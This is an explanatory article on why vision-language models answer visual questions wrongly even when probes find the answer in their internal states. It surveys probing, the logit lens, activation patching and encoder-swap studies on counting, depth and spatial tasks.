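# Vision-language models that fail to report information their visual encoders contain

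## How a vision-language model answers, and how its internal states are read

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text, usually a question about the image, and answers in text. VLMs can transcribe documents and discuss charts, but they often fail on questions that people can answer at a glance: how many legs an animal has, which of two objects is nearer the camera, or which point in one photograph matches a marked point in another. For many of these questions, researchers can recover the right answer from the numbers inside the network even when the model's text is wrong, either by training a small classifier on its internal states or by simply comparing its image features. They disagree about why the model answers wrongly in these cases.

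In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built a set of counterfactual images, which are familiar pictures with one detail altered, such as a bird with a third leg. When asked "How many legs does this animal have?", Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters, answers 2 for both an ordinary ostrich and a three-legged one. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) trained classifiers to predict a count from the model's state at each layer and ran them on edited images of this kind. Among the images for which the model gave the familiar count, a classifier at some intermediate layer put more than half its probability on the true count, such as 3 for a three-legged bird, in 49.8% of cases. For the larger 7B model, the share was 62.5%.

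### From image to answer

Most open VLMs have three parts: a pretrained vision encoder, a projector and a language model (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025, *Hidden in plain sight*). The vision encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one set-up in which a view of 336 by 336 pixels yields a 24-by-24 grid of 576 vectors, one for each patch 14 pixels wide. Each vector also carries information from other patches, because every patch exchanges information with every other inside the encoder. Some encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP, learned from images paired with text, while DINOv2 learned from images alone.

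The projector maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's input space. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer projector that compresses each 2-by-2 block of encoder vectors into one visual token, so a 24-by-24 grid would become 144 tokens. Each visual token is a vector of the same length as the vectors that represent words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that Qwen2.5-VL places the visual tokens in the context alongside the word vectors.

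The language model then passes the whole row of vectors through a stack of layers, 36 of them in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Each layer makes two additions to the vector at each position. An attention step adds information collected from other positions, and a small network (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron) then adds the result of processing the position by itself:

y = x + Attention(x), then z = y + MLP(y)

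The formula omits a normalising step before each addition. The vector at a position after a given layer is called the position's state at that layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state of the final prompt token by an output matrix. This gives a score, called a logit, for every word or word-piece in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the first word of the answer. In the ostrich example, the answer depends on whether "2" or "3" has the higher logit.

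The language model uses a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025) gives the usual order of the input as a system prompt, then the visual tokens, then the question. Because the question comes after the visual tokens, the states at the image positions are the same at every layer whether the question is about the ostrich's legs or the colour of the sky.

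Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, measured this in Qwen3-VL by comparing the states of the image patches with those the same image produces on its own. The mean cosine similarity was 0.91 when the question came after the image (1 means the same direction), and they attribute the remaining difference to the system prompt, which comes before the image. The mean fell to 0.86 when the question came first, and to 0.62 in the most affected patches, so question-first prompts are an exception to the rule. Moving the question ahead of the image also lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score on NaturalBench from 0.351 to 0.270, under a metric that credits a group of paired questions only if all the answers are right.

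Qwen3-VL also departs from the three-part picture because visual information enters its language model at several points. Its DeepStack mechanism takes features from three depths of the vision encoder and adds them to the states in the first three language-model layers. The encoder also computes these features without receiving the question.

When the image comes before the question, as is usual, the visual tokens have to carry whatever any question might need. The model selects from this information later, at the question tokens and the final prompt token. Abhinandan and colleagues examined the last step by blocking attention links in Qwen3-VL-8B on 250 yes/no pairs. With the question last, blocking the final token's direct access to the image at all layers left accuracy unchanged at 58.8%, while blocking its access to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. Presumably the image information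 reached the final token through the question tokens, which had already attended to the image. Measurements on the visual tokens and on the final prompt token can therefore give quite different results for the same error.

### Tools for reading a state and for changing it

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train on the states of a frozen model, meaning one whose weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, w·h + b. If the probe is a classifier, it classifies the state by whether the sum is above or below zero. A nonlinear probe replaces the sum with a small network. Suppose a state marks an object as "nearer" when two of its coordinates have the same sign and as "farther" when the signs differ. No weighted sum separates the two cases, but a network with one hidden layer can.

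Depth information in Qwen3-VL seems to change form as it passes through the language model. In *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026), the error of a linear probe for depth rises from 0.074 at the first language-model layer to 0.907 at the last, but a nonlinear probe still achieves 0.074 at the last layer, so the information persists in a form that the linear probe misses. Depth can also become easier for a linear probe to read, as it does at the projector of Qwen3-VL-8B. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a linear probe that predicts which of two objects is closer scores 74.0% just before the projector and 99.7% on the vectors that enter the language model. Since the projector only transforms what the encoder supplies, this jump shows where depth becomes linearly accessible, and the information may exist well before that point. A failed probe therefore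 does not prove that information is absent, and *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) includes this caveat about its own near-chance results on 14 frozen encoders.

Some answers can be read from an encoder without training a probe. Fu and colleagues gave models two pictures of the same scene under different light or from different viewpoints, with a reference point in the first picture and four candidate points in the second. To answer from the encoder alone, they computed the cosine similarity between the patch vector at the reference point and the patch vector at each candidate, then chose the candidate with the highest similarity. This is a direct readout, an answer from encoder features without the language model. With DINOv2, the direct readout was right 81.9% of the time. A VLM built on the same encoder, with identical weights, was right 17.0% of the time, and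 the difference of 64.9 points is the readout gap. When the VLM received a blank image, it was right 25.1% of the time, which is the blind baseline. For the question of which object is closer, however, the team did train a depth-predicting head on the encoder.

The logit lens applies the model's own output matrix directly to an intermediate state, skipping the remaining layers, to produce a ranking of vocabulary words. At a late layer of Qwen3-VL, Abhinandan and colleagues obtained "soccer" from patches that show a crowd and "striped" from patches that show a cat. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) turned such rankings into a score. For a yellow car, they take the patches inside the car's bounding box and compute the fraction of rival colour words that rank below "yellow". They then train a logistic regression on these scores from all layers, so their method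 combines the logit lens with a probe.

Activation patching replaces an internal state instead of reading it. Zhou and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B on both images of a pair, copied the final prompt token's state at one layer from the edited image's run into the ordinary image's run, and let the remaining layers run. They measured the change in the margin, which is the logit of the edited count minus the logit of the familiar one. Copies in the first half of the layers hardly changed it. The average shift jumped from 0.067 to 0.223 at layer 27 and reached 0.301 at the last layer. Copying the state at the last layer reproduces the edited run's output, so 0.301 is also the average effect of the edit itself. This is a small effect, which multiplies the odds of the edited count against the familiar one by about 1.35. Consistent with this, across 197 pairs the model answered correctly on 138 of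 the ordinary images and 6 of the edited ones. The weak effect of the earlier copies is harder to interpret, because the later layers still attend to the ordinary image's visual tokens, which the copy leaves in place, and may overwrite the copied information.

Steering adds a chosen direction to a state. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) averaged the states of objects in each quadrant of the image and used the difference between two averages as a direction, such as from top-left to bottom-right. They replaced an object's state h with h + α(c′ − c), where c and c′ are the averages for the object's actual quadrant and the target quadrant, and α is the steering strength, usually 5. Any large change to a state can alter the answer, so they subtracted the effect of adding a random direction of equal size. In all ten models they tested, steering had almost no effect in roughly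 the first eight layers but changed some answers in the middle or deeper layers.

### Three senses in which a model may have an answer

These tools support different claims, and the phrase "the model has the answer" can stand for any of them.

In the weakest sense, a model contains the answer if a trained probe can decode it from some internal state. In *CueClash* (2026), a linear probe recovers the relative depth of objects from Qwen3-VL-4B with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), but the model answers only 61.8% of the medium-difficulty questions correctly. The paper interprets the probe result as evidence that a linear probe can read the information, which does not show that the model uses it in its computation.

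A stricter sense requires that the model's own output layer can decode the answer, which the logit lens tests. Apart from the normalising step, the lens is a fixed linear map, so a linear probe could in principle find whatever the lens finds. The lens can miss information that a probe finds, because the probe can use a direction to which the output matrix gives no weight. At the last layer, on the final prompt token, the lens gives the model's own prediction. A VLM that answers 2 for the three-legged ostrich therefore cannot have 3 in this sense at that point, though it may at an earlier layer or on a visual token.

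The remaining sense is causal effectiveness, which an answer has if changing the state that carries it changes the model's output. Information can be decodable at a layer without being causally effective there. Wang and Xu's quadrant directions are decodable from around the fourth to the eighth layer, but intervening along them changes the answer only at later layers. An intervention tests only the direction and position the researchers chose, so a null result does not rule out an effect through others.

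### What average accuracies say about individual errors

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and a probe on its internal states gets 90 right, the right answer was decodable for at least 30 of the model's 40 errors, and perhaps for all of them. The minimum is 30 because the probe's 10 errors could all fall among the model's 40. If the probe gets only 70 right, its 30 errors could all fall there too, so the minimum drops to 10, while the maximum is still 40.

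If the probe gets p of N questions right and the model gets m right, the number of questions that the probe gets right and the model gets wrong is at least p − m, which is the readout gap (or zero, if the gap is negative), and at most the smaller of p and N − m. This overlap can be large even when the gap is zero. A model and a probe that both score 60 might succeed on different questions, and the probe could then be right on every question the model gets wrong.

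The accuracies that Fu and colleagues report allow the same arithmetic on real tasks. The figures below are per 100 questions.

| Case | Probe or readout right | Model right | Model wrong | Overlap at least | Overlap at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, strong probe | 90 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Invented example, weaker probe | 70 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Which object is closer, DINOv2 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 34.7 | 23.4 | 34.7 |
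| Matching object parts, DINOv2 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 77.5 | 31.1 | 53.6 |
| Matching object parts, CLIP | 38.4 | 29.7 | 70.3 | 8.7 | 38.4 |

On the depth question, the readout was right on at least two thirds of the VLM's errors. For matching object parts with CLIP, the share is between 12% and 55%. Chance also inflates these numbers. The depth question has two choices, so random guessing would be right on about half of any set of errors.

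Finding out how often a model errs despite having encoded evidence for the right answer requires running the probe on the errors themselves. Veikherman and colleagues did this for questions about the colour, material and shape of objects. They call an error a utilization failure if the evidence for the right answer was encoded and a representation failure if it was not. They estimate that utilization failures make up 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. After allowing for the probe's mistakes, they estimate that the shares are at least 77.5% and 61.0%, respectively. This correction relies on an assumption about how the probe behaves when the evidence is truly present or absent, which nobody can observe directly.

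### The competing explanations

The readout gap has four competing explanations, and different ones may hold for different tasks. The vision encoder may miss the answer. It may capture the answer but pass it on in a form the language model cannot read. The language model may receive readable information and not use it. Or the language prior, the answer that text alone or familiarity with the object makes likely, may override the visual evidence. *CounterCount* (2026) reports that the accuracy of 16 VLMs drops from 91.6% on ordinary images to 49.5% on counterfactual ones. Sceptics reply that a successful probe is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) decoded "above" versus "below" from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 94% accuracy, yet the model answered those questions just as well when a gray blank replaced the image.

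## The view that the vision encoder misses the answer

If an encoder produced the same vectors for a dog facing left and a dog facing right, no projector or language model could tell the two pictures apart. The VLM would have to guess or rely on its language prior. This is the simplest explanation for a wrong answer, and it arose as a criticism of CLIP, the encoder most open VLMs used at the time.

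### CLIP-blind pairs

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs of pictures that CLIP embeds almost identically although people see plain differences. To find candidates automatically, they computed one overall vector per picture with CLIP and another with DINOv2, and kept pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. They call these CLIP-blind pairs.

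They then inspected pairs by hand and wrote questions about the differences, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. The benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so guessing between two options yields 25%. A model that cannot distinguish the pictures gives the same answer for both and scores zero on the pair, which is worse than guessing. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. All the models except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%. LLaVA-1.5, a VLM with a CLIP encoder, scored 24.7%.

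To link these failures to CLIP, Tong and colleagues sorted the questions into nine patterns, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, and tested CLIP models without a language model. Each model had to match two pictures to two short descriptions. The original CLIP matched 19.3% of the pairs, and the best of its larger successors matched 39.3%. More data and larger networks clearly helped with only two patterns, colour and state. Across the nine patterns, CLIP's scores correlated above 0.7 with those of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP. This suggests a link, but the correlation is based on only nine points, and the matching test also depends on CLIP's text encoder, which has to distinguish "facing left" from "facing right".

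A more direct test was to add DINOv2 features. Interleaving DINOv2 tokens with CLIP tokens raised the original LLaVA from 5.5% to 16.7% on MMVP, while a higher image resolution alone raised it only to 6.0%. LLaVA-1.5 gained less, from 24.7% to 28.0%, which is about five more pairs out of 150. With DINOv2 replacing CLIP entirely, LLaVA scored 13.4%, and its score on a general instruction-following test fell from 81.8 to 68.5. The 13.4% is hard to explain if the encoder is the problem, because the pairs were chosen so that DINOv2 gives their two pictures quite different vectors, yet the VLM built on it still did worse than guessing.

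Other researchers quickly took up the idea. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024) uses pairs with CLIP similarities between 0.96 and 0.99 to quickly find questions that models are likely to get wrong. *Law of Vision Representation in MLLMs* (2024) attributes CLIP's reported lack of visual detail to poor correspondence, meaning that patches showing the same thing do not get similar enough vectors.

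*Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, a reply published the same year (2024), kept LLaVA-1.5-7B's CLIP encoder and changed only how the model chooses output words, adding a correction that discourages it from relying on its language prior. The model then performed as well as the version with interleaved DINOv2 features. At least some of the MMVP errors that the extra features fixed could therefore be fixed without them.

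Scores have also risen without a change of encoder. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, scores each MMVP question separately, so guessing yields about 50%. LLaVA-1.5 answers 53% correctly and LLaVA-NeXT answers 62%, with the same CLIP architecture at the same resolution setting. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot identify what helped, but a CLIP-based VLM can evidently score higher than LLaVA-1.5 did. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has a different encoder, answers 75% correctly. It must therefore get both questions right in at least about half of the pairs, but it still scores well below people.

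### Why matching captions might lose detail

CLIP learns from batches of images and their captions. For each image i, it computes the similarity s between the image's overall vector and the vector of every caption j in the batch, and training reduces the loss

L = −log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) )

where s_ii is the similarity to the image's own caption and τ is a scaling constant. The loss falls when an image is closer to its own caption than to the others. It therefore rewards only those details that help to pick out the right caption. "A dog on the grass" fits a dog facing either way, so training pulls both pictures towards the same text vector and gives the encoder no reason to record the direction. Position and exact number have the same problem whenever captions leave them out.

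The loss also applies to one vector for the whole image, so patch vectors are trained only through their contribution to it. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (Alam, Murali and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with encoders whose training objectives apply to individual patches. DINOv2 is trained to predict masked parts of the image, and AIMv2 is trained with a decoder that generates both image patches and text. SigLIP, a variant of CLIP, changes the form of the loss but still compares whole images with captions. Its successor, SigLIP2, adds patch-level objectives only in the last 20% of training.

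This argument about incentives explains why an encoder might discard a detail, but a network can also keep information that its training never rewarded.

### Overall vectors and patch vectors

The obvious objection to the CLIP-blind pairs is that Tong and colleagues selected them by their overall vectors, while the projector receives the patch vectors. Suppose, for simplicity, that the overall vector were the average of two patch vectors, u on the left and v on the right. Swapping them would not change the average, since (u + v)/2 = (v + u)/2, but a language model that receives the patches in order could still tell which was on the left.

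Even the overall vectors differ. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are √(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32 apart. If that difference consistently reflects which way the dog is facing, a linear probe could use it. Cosine similarity measures how much the vectors differ overall, so a high score doesn't rule out a small difference that contains the answer.

Fu and colleagues' patch comparisons beat VLMs built on the same encoders, which confirms that the objection holds on at least some tasks. The objection also applies to probes. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* reports that probes trained on averaged patch features from 100 examples rarely recover exact decompositions of objects, yet exact counts are recoverable from both encoders examined.

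### Swapping the encoder

If the encoder causes the errors, a better one should reduce them when the rest of the model stays the same. *Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch* (Alam, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tests this by comparing CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2 as encoders for LLaVA-1.5, with the same language model, training data and training procedure.

They also tested two-dimensional position encoding (2D-RoPE). A standard language model marks each token's place in a single sequence, so when it reads a 24-by-24 grid row by row, a patch is one step from its right-hand neighbour but 24 steps from the patch directly below. 2D-RoPE encodes row and column separately in the vectors that attention compares. The team's two papers describe its location differently. *Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch* places it in the attention that combines image and text, while the conclusion of *The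 Spatial Blindspot* places it inside the image encoder. The results therefore don't show which component it affects.

The table gives the main results as percentages. MMVP and CV-Bench 2D test a mixture of visual skills, TopViewRS uses maps seen from above, VSR tests spatial relations, and the last two benchmarks test counting.

| Benchmark | CLIP baseline | CLIP + 2D | SigLIP | AIMv2 | AIMv2 + 2D |
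|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | 57.7 | 51.3 | 43.3 | 51.3 | 56.0 |
| CV-Bench 2D | 49.0 | 44.3 | 41.2 | 46.6 | 43.2 |
| TopViewRS | 38.4 | 28.3 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.8 |
| VSR | 55.8 | 57.2 | 54.9 | 56.2 | 60.3 |
| TallyQA | 70.7 | 65.4 | 67.2 | 71.0 | 69.0 |
| CountBenchQA | 46.8 | 29.0 | 58.1 | 73.9 | 71.9 |

AIMv2's gain of 27.1 points on CountBenchQA is the strongest evidence here for the encoder view, but AIMv2 gained only 0.3 points on TallyQA, the other counting benchmark. In the papers' text, AIMv2 has the best LLaVA score on CV-Bench 2D, but in their table the CLIP baseline scores higher. The baseline also beats every variant on TopViewRS and on MMVP, the benchmark made from CLIP's supposed blind spots.

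With all four encoders, two-dimensional positions raised the score on VSR and lowered it on both counting benchmarks, a more consistent pattern than the papers' description of "mixed" results suggests. The best VSR score was still only 60.3%, compared with 89.1% for Qwen2.5-VL, which was trained on different data.

Alam and colleagues suggest that the captions in AIMv2's training data may have helped with counting, so even the large gain may not come from its patch-level objective. They resized images to 256 by 256 pixels, and resolution remains an untested confounder. They also did not probe the encoders, so they cannot tell whether an encoder that improves the answers contains more information or presents the same information in a form that is easier for the language model to learn from.

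### Objects at a distance

The encoder view has a more physical basis when objects are small. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to create street scenes that differ in one respect, such as whether a pedestrian is present, which of a truck's blinkers is on or which way a bicycle is heading. They placed the object between 5 and 50 metres from the camera and trained linear probes at every layer of six small VLMs. They reported the score a′ = (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the probe's accuracy and c is chance accuracy, so guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1.

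The team distinguishes two kinds of error. In a "perceptual failure", a linear probe cannot recover the answer at the model's last layer. In a "cognitive failure", the probe can recover it but the model still answers wrongly. At 5 metres, for example, a probe on InternVL3.5's final prompt token identifies the lit blinker almost perfectly, while the model's own answers are close to chance. A perceptual failure need not begin in the encoder, because the model may lose the information anywhere before the last layer. The team uses "not encoded" to mean "not linearly encoded".

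By the middle-to-late encoder layers, the probes detected whether an object was present with nearly perfect accuracy at 5 to 20 metres, but did worse at 30 to 50 metres. This gap arose inside the encoder. At 30 metres, a pedestrian takes up a box of only 49 by 92 pixels in a 1920-by-1080 image, and a traffic barrel takes up only 34 by 43.

The language model recovered part of the loss. For pedestrians at 50 metres, Ovis2.5's score rose by 32% between the first and last language-model layers. The information behind that rise can only have come from the encoder, so the earlier probes must have missed it.

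The blinker results depend on how the probe summarises the patches. When Theodoridis and colleagues averaged all the patch vectors, the encoder probes scored close to zero. When they averaged the left and right parts of the image separately, the score at 5 metres reached about 0.85 for Ovis2.5 and 0.73 for Qwen3-VL. The encoders had kept the blinker's position in the arrangement of the patches. In the middle of the language model, the scores from the whole-image average and from the final token jumped from roughly 0.1 to 0.9 at short distances.

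At 20 metres and beyond, neither method recovered the blinker well from the encoder, and the language model did not recover it either. This is the study's best candidate for a representation failure. But a lit blinker at that distance probably covers very few patches, and averaging them with the other patches in that part of the image could hide a signal that the individual patches still carry.

For orientation, the point of failure depends on distance. At 5 and 10 metres, Ovis2.5's encoder keeps enough spatial structure for probes to recover a bicycle's direction, but probes in the language model do poorly, so the team places the short-range bottleneck in the language model. At 20 metres or more, the encoder probes' scores also approach zero. The team checked its presence and count probes on real street photographs, where the presence probes were right 81.5% to 97.6% of the time. The pedestrians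 in those photographs were all about 5 metres away, so the evidence for a decline with distance comes from simulated scenes.

### Images on which the model ignores an edit

Zhang tested whether a model's answer depends on the part of the picture that the question concerns. For each question, an object detector located the relevant region, which Zhang then blurred. A sensitivity index measures how far the probabilities of the next word moved:

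VSI = KL(p_clean ‖ p_blurred)

The score is zero if the probabilities stay the same. Zhang treats questions that score below 0.05 as insensitive, and these made up between 40% and 97% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark.

Zhang then took 83 images on which Qwen3-VL was insensitive and trained a linear probe on each of six models' encoders to tell the blurred version from the clean one. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time on these images, and 86% to 91% of the time on images where the blur did affect Qwen3-VL's output. In every model, the probe did 12 to 16 points worse on the insensitive images. This fits the view that the encoder misses the answer, since the edits that didn't change the output were also harder to detect in the encoder. The models also tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with a mean rank correlation of 0.40. Zhang suspects this is because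 their encoders had similar pretraining.

Zhang nevertheless concludes that the models fail to pass the information on, because the probes detected most of the blurs while the models' top answer changed on only 2% to 11% of the images. Zhang subtracts the second rate from the first and reports a gap of 66 to 71 points. But a probe that learned nothing would still be right half the time, so an answer-change rate of 2% would produce a gap of 48 points even if the encoder held no information about the blur.

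The probe also detects blur, which is different from detecting the answer. A blurred cup may still be recognisable as a cup, and then the model is right to keep its answer. On MMVP, Qwen3-VL made errors on 15% of the least sensitive fifth of questions and on 25% of the most sensitive fifth. If the blurred region is small or unimportant, the blur could be both harder to detect and less relevant to the answer, which would explain the weaker probes without any encoder failure.

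*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) uses pictures that conflict with expectations to make a more pertinent comparison, between the evidence encoded when a model answers correctly and when it errs. About a tenth of the way through Qwen2-VL's layers, a probe's average confidence was 0.905 when the model followed the image and 0.909 when it followed its prior instead. The two figures were similarly close in most of the other six models, so weak encoding does not seem to explain those errors.

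### What would establish a representation failure

Two pictures with different right answers but identical patch vectors would be conclusive evidence that the encoder misses the answer. The projector and language model would receive the same input for both pictures, so with the same question and no random sampling they would give the same answer, which could be right for at most one picture. Exact matches are unlikely in practice, so researchers would need to show that a relevant change, such as turning a dog to face the other way, alters the patch vectors no more than an irrelevant one, such as slightly recompressing the file. They would also need to show that this small difference contains no consistent information about the answer.

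That last step requires probes, which should include nonlinear versions and take the separate patch vectors and their positions as input. They should also cover every encoder layer that feeds the language model. In Qwen3-VL-2B these are layers 6, 12, 18 and 24, so even if a probe failed at layer 24, the language model could still receive the answer from the other three. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) offers a useful design for charts. Its probes predict the coordinates of data points at each layer of the encoder and the language model. The test images contain combinations of coordinates that were absent from training, so a probe cannot succeed by memorising whole positions.

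A failed probe also needs a positive control. The same kind of probe should succeed with another encoder on the same pictures at the same resolution. Otherwise, the first probe may have failed because the pictures were too small to read or the training set was too small to learn from. Putting the second encoder into the VLM, with matched training, should then correct the VLM's errors in the cases where the first encoder's probe failed. Of these two tests, Alam and colleagues ran only the swap, and Theodoridis and colleagues ran only the probe. The truck's blinker at 20 metres would be a good case for running both, with a probe that reads the individual patches around the light.

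## The view that the answer becomes unreadable between the encoder and the language model

An answer that the vision encoder has recorded can be lost before the model produces its first word. The projector may discard it, or the projector and the language model's layers may convert it into a form that later layers cannot use.

No later layer or probe can recover information that the projector discards, but a change of form keeps the information. Suppose a state stores an object's depth d as the pair (s, s·d), where s is +1 in bright pictures and −1 in dark ones. Multiplying the two numbers gives s²·d = d, so a small network can recover the depth exactly. But if bright and dark pictures are equally common at every depth, both numbers average zero at every depth, and a linear probe can do no better than guess the mean depth each time.

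If a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds on the same states, the information has changed form. If both fail, but the same kinds of probe succeed on the states just before the suspected loss, the information may be lost.

### Loss in the projector

In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured the projector's effect in two ways. They compared each image's nearest neighbours (the images with the most similar vectors) before and after projection. They also reconstructed the encoder's vectors from the projected ones, patch by patch, and treated large errors as a sign of lost information. Areas of an image with high loss reliably predicted where the models struggled to answer questions.

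A projector can change which points are nearest neighbours without losing information. For example, of the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the second is nearest to the first. If a projector triples the first coordinate, the third becomes nearest to the first, but dividing that coordinate by three recovers the original points. Reconstruction error is a more direct measure of information loss, and its correlation with wrong answers makes it more relevant. But a cluttered or finely detailed area of an image could be both hard to reconstruct and hard to answer questions about, so the correlation does not establish that the projector caused the errors.

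Projectors seem to lose little information about coarse properties. In *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, Billa (2026) trained linear probes before and after the projector in three VLMs. The largest drop in accuracy at identifying an object's category was 1.4 points, from 78.4% to 77.0% in LLaVA-1.5. Accuracy at predicting the number of objects, tested in two of the models, rose slightly. Relative depth in Qwen3-VL-8B also becomes much easier for a linear probe to read at the projector (see the first section). However, Billa averaged the vectors over the whole image, so Billa's probes could miss the loss of a small detail in a few patches. Li and colleagues' patch-level measure is designed to find such losses.

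### Depth in the layers of Qwen3-VL

The clearest reported change of form concerns depth. *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* reports results from probes trained to predict the true depth at each image patch from the state at that patch. On patches not used in training, the linear probe's mean absolute error (the average size of the difference between predicted and true depth) grows about twelvefold through the language model, to the 0.907 mentioned earlier, while a nonlinear probe still predicts depth well at the last layer. The paper concludes that the model keeps depth but entangles it with other information, so that later computation cannot easily use it.

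The error of 0.907 is hard to interpret without the error of a probe that always makes the same guess, for comparison. If the depths are on a scale from 0 to 1, always guessing 0.5 gives an average error of at most 0.5. An error of 0.907 would then be worse than that of a constant guess, and would suggest that the linear probe had fitted its training patches badly.

The last layer is also an odd place to test what the model can use. An image position can influence the final prompt token only through attention in a later layer, so its output from the last layer cannot affect the answer. Depth information could therefore be unreadable there without harming the answer, if attention had already copied it to the question tokens in the middle of the network.

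To test whether the change of form causes wrong answers, the team injected depth features into the model. They took true depth maps from a depth sensor, encoded them with CLIP, converted the results with a fitted linear projection and wrote them onto the visual-token positions at the first language-model layer. The test used 5,669 pairs of regions in indoor photographs from the NYU Depth V2 dataset. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy at identifying the closer region rose from 75.5% to 88.6%, nearly as high as the 89.8% it reached with the true depth map as an image in place of the photograph. The injection also worked on pairs where the lower region in the picture was farther away, contrary to the usual pattern. Accuracy on those pairs was 86.3%, within 0.2 points of the result with the depth map.

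The team argues that the injection would not have helped if the model had simply failed to perceive depth. But the injected features came from a sensor, so they would also help a model that had no depth information of its own. The injection also did not supply depth in a new form, since depth was already linearly readable at the first layer, and later layers presumably treat the injected features the same way. The experiment shows that the language model can use accurate depth information at the visual-token positions, but not why it answered wrongly before.

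### Stating the depth relation in words

The same team's remedy, Depth-Ordinal Prompting, leaves the VLM unchanged. A separate network, DepthAnything-v2, estimates depth from the photograph. The method averages the estimates inside each object's bounding box, compares the averages and adds the result to the question as a sentence, such as "the chair appears closer than the table". The table compares this method with other ways of giving Qwen3-VL-8B depth information. It shows the percentage of correct answers on two benchmarks that ask which object is closer or farther.

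| Added to the photograph and question | EmbSpatial | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.3 | 92.8 |
| Depth map as a second image | 69.4 | 92.1 |
| Each object's depth as a number | 53.8 | 83.9 |
| Captions describing the scene in depth layers | 73.0 | 93.5 |
| One sentence comparing the objects | 73.9 | 93.7 |

The paper's main claim is that depth information lowers accuracy when given as an image and raises it when given as text. In this table, adding a depth image to the photograph made almost no difference. The large losses, such as a fall from 92.8% to 70.1% on CV-Bench, occurred when an estimated depth map replaced the photograph. Giving depth as numbers in the text also lowered accuracy on EmbSpatial, by 15.5 points. The model may have misinterpreted the numbers, because DepthAnything-v2 gives nearer objects larger values. The model also had to compare the numbers itself, whereas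 the successful sentence stated the result of the comparison.

On the NYU pairs, adding the sentence raised the scores of six models from between 41.1% and 75.5% to between 95.2% and 97.3%. The similar final scores suggest that the models mostly repeated the sentence, and that the scores reflect the quality of the depth estimator. One comparison does support the claim about form. Qwen3-VL scored 97.2% with a sentence based on estimated depth and 89.8% with the sensor's depth map, so an image of accurate depth was harder to use than a sentence giving less accurate depth.

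Models can still answer correctly when the sentence is wrong if the photograph is clear. The sentence was wrong on 17.6% of the CV-Bench questions, and Qwen3-VL answered 84.4% of those correctly, 5.7 points fewer than without the sentence. On BLINK's relative-depth questions, which ask about abstract point markers, the sentence was right only 58% of the time and accuracy fell by 22.6 points. On HallusionBench, a set of visual illusions and trick questions, accuracy fell by 6.6 points. The remedy is useful where a reliable depth estimate is available. But the answer comes from outside the VLM, so the remedy's success doesn't show what form the model's own depth information takes.

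### Mismatched decoding

Billa offers a general reason why a language model might fail to use information that a probe can read. In communication theory, a mismatched decoder is a receiver designed for one kind of signal and applied to another. Billa argues that a language model trained mainly on text is in this position when it receives visual tokens. Given a prompt c and a state z, it scores each possible next word y by a fixed rule, ℓ(c, z, y) = log q(y | z, c), where q is the model's probability for the word. The amount of information this rule can extract is called the generalised mutual information (GMI):

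GMI = E[ ℓ(C, Z, Y) − log E exp ℓ(C, Z′, Y) ]

Here Y is the correct next word, Z is the state that goes with it and Z′ is a randomly drawn state. The GMI is high if the correct word scores much better with its own state than with a random one. Billa's printed definition draws Z′ only from states with the same correct word. By Jensen's inequality, that version can never be above zero. The standard definition draws Z′ regardless of the correct word, and the main result holds for it too:

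|GMI_image − GMI_text| ≤ (1 + e^(L·D)) · L · W

W is the average Wasserstein distance between image states and text states, which is how far the points in one set would have to move, on average, to turn it into the other. L is the most that the log-probability can change per unit of movement, and D is the diameter of the region that contains the states. The proof assumes that L and D are finite and that the image and text data have the same prompts and correct next words.

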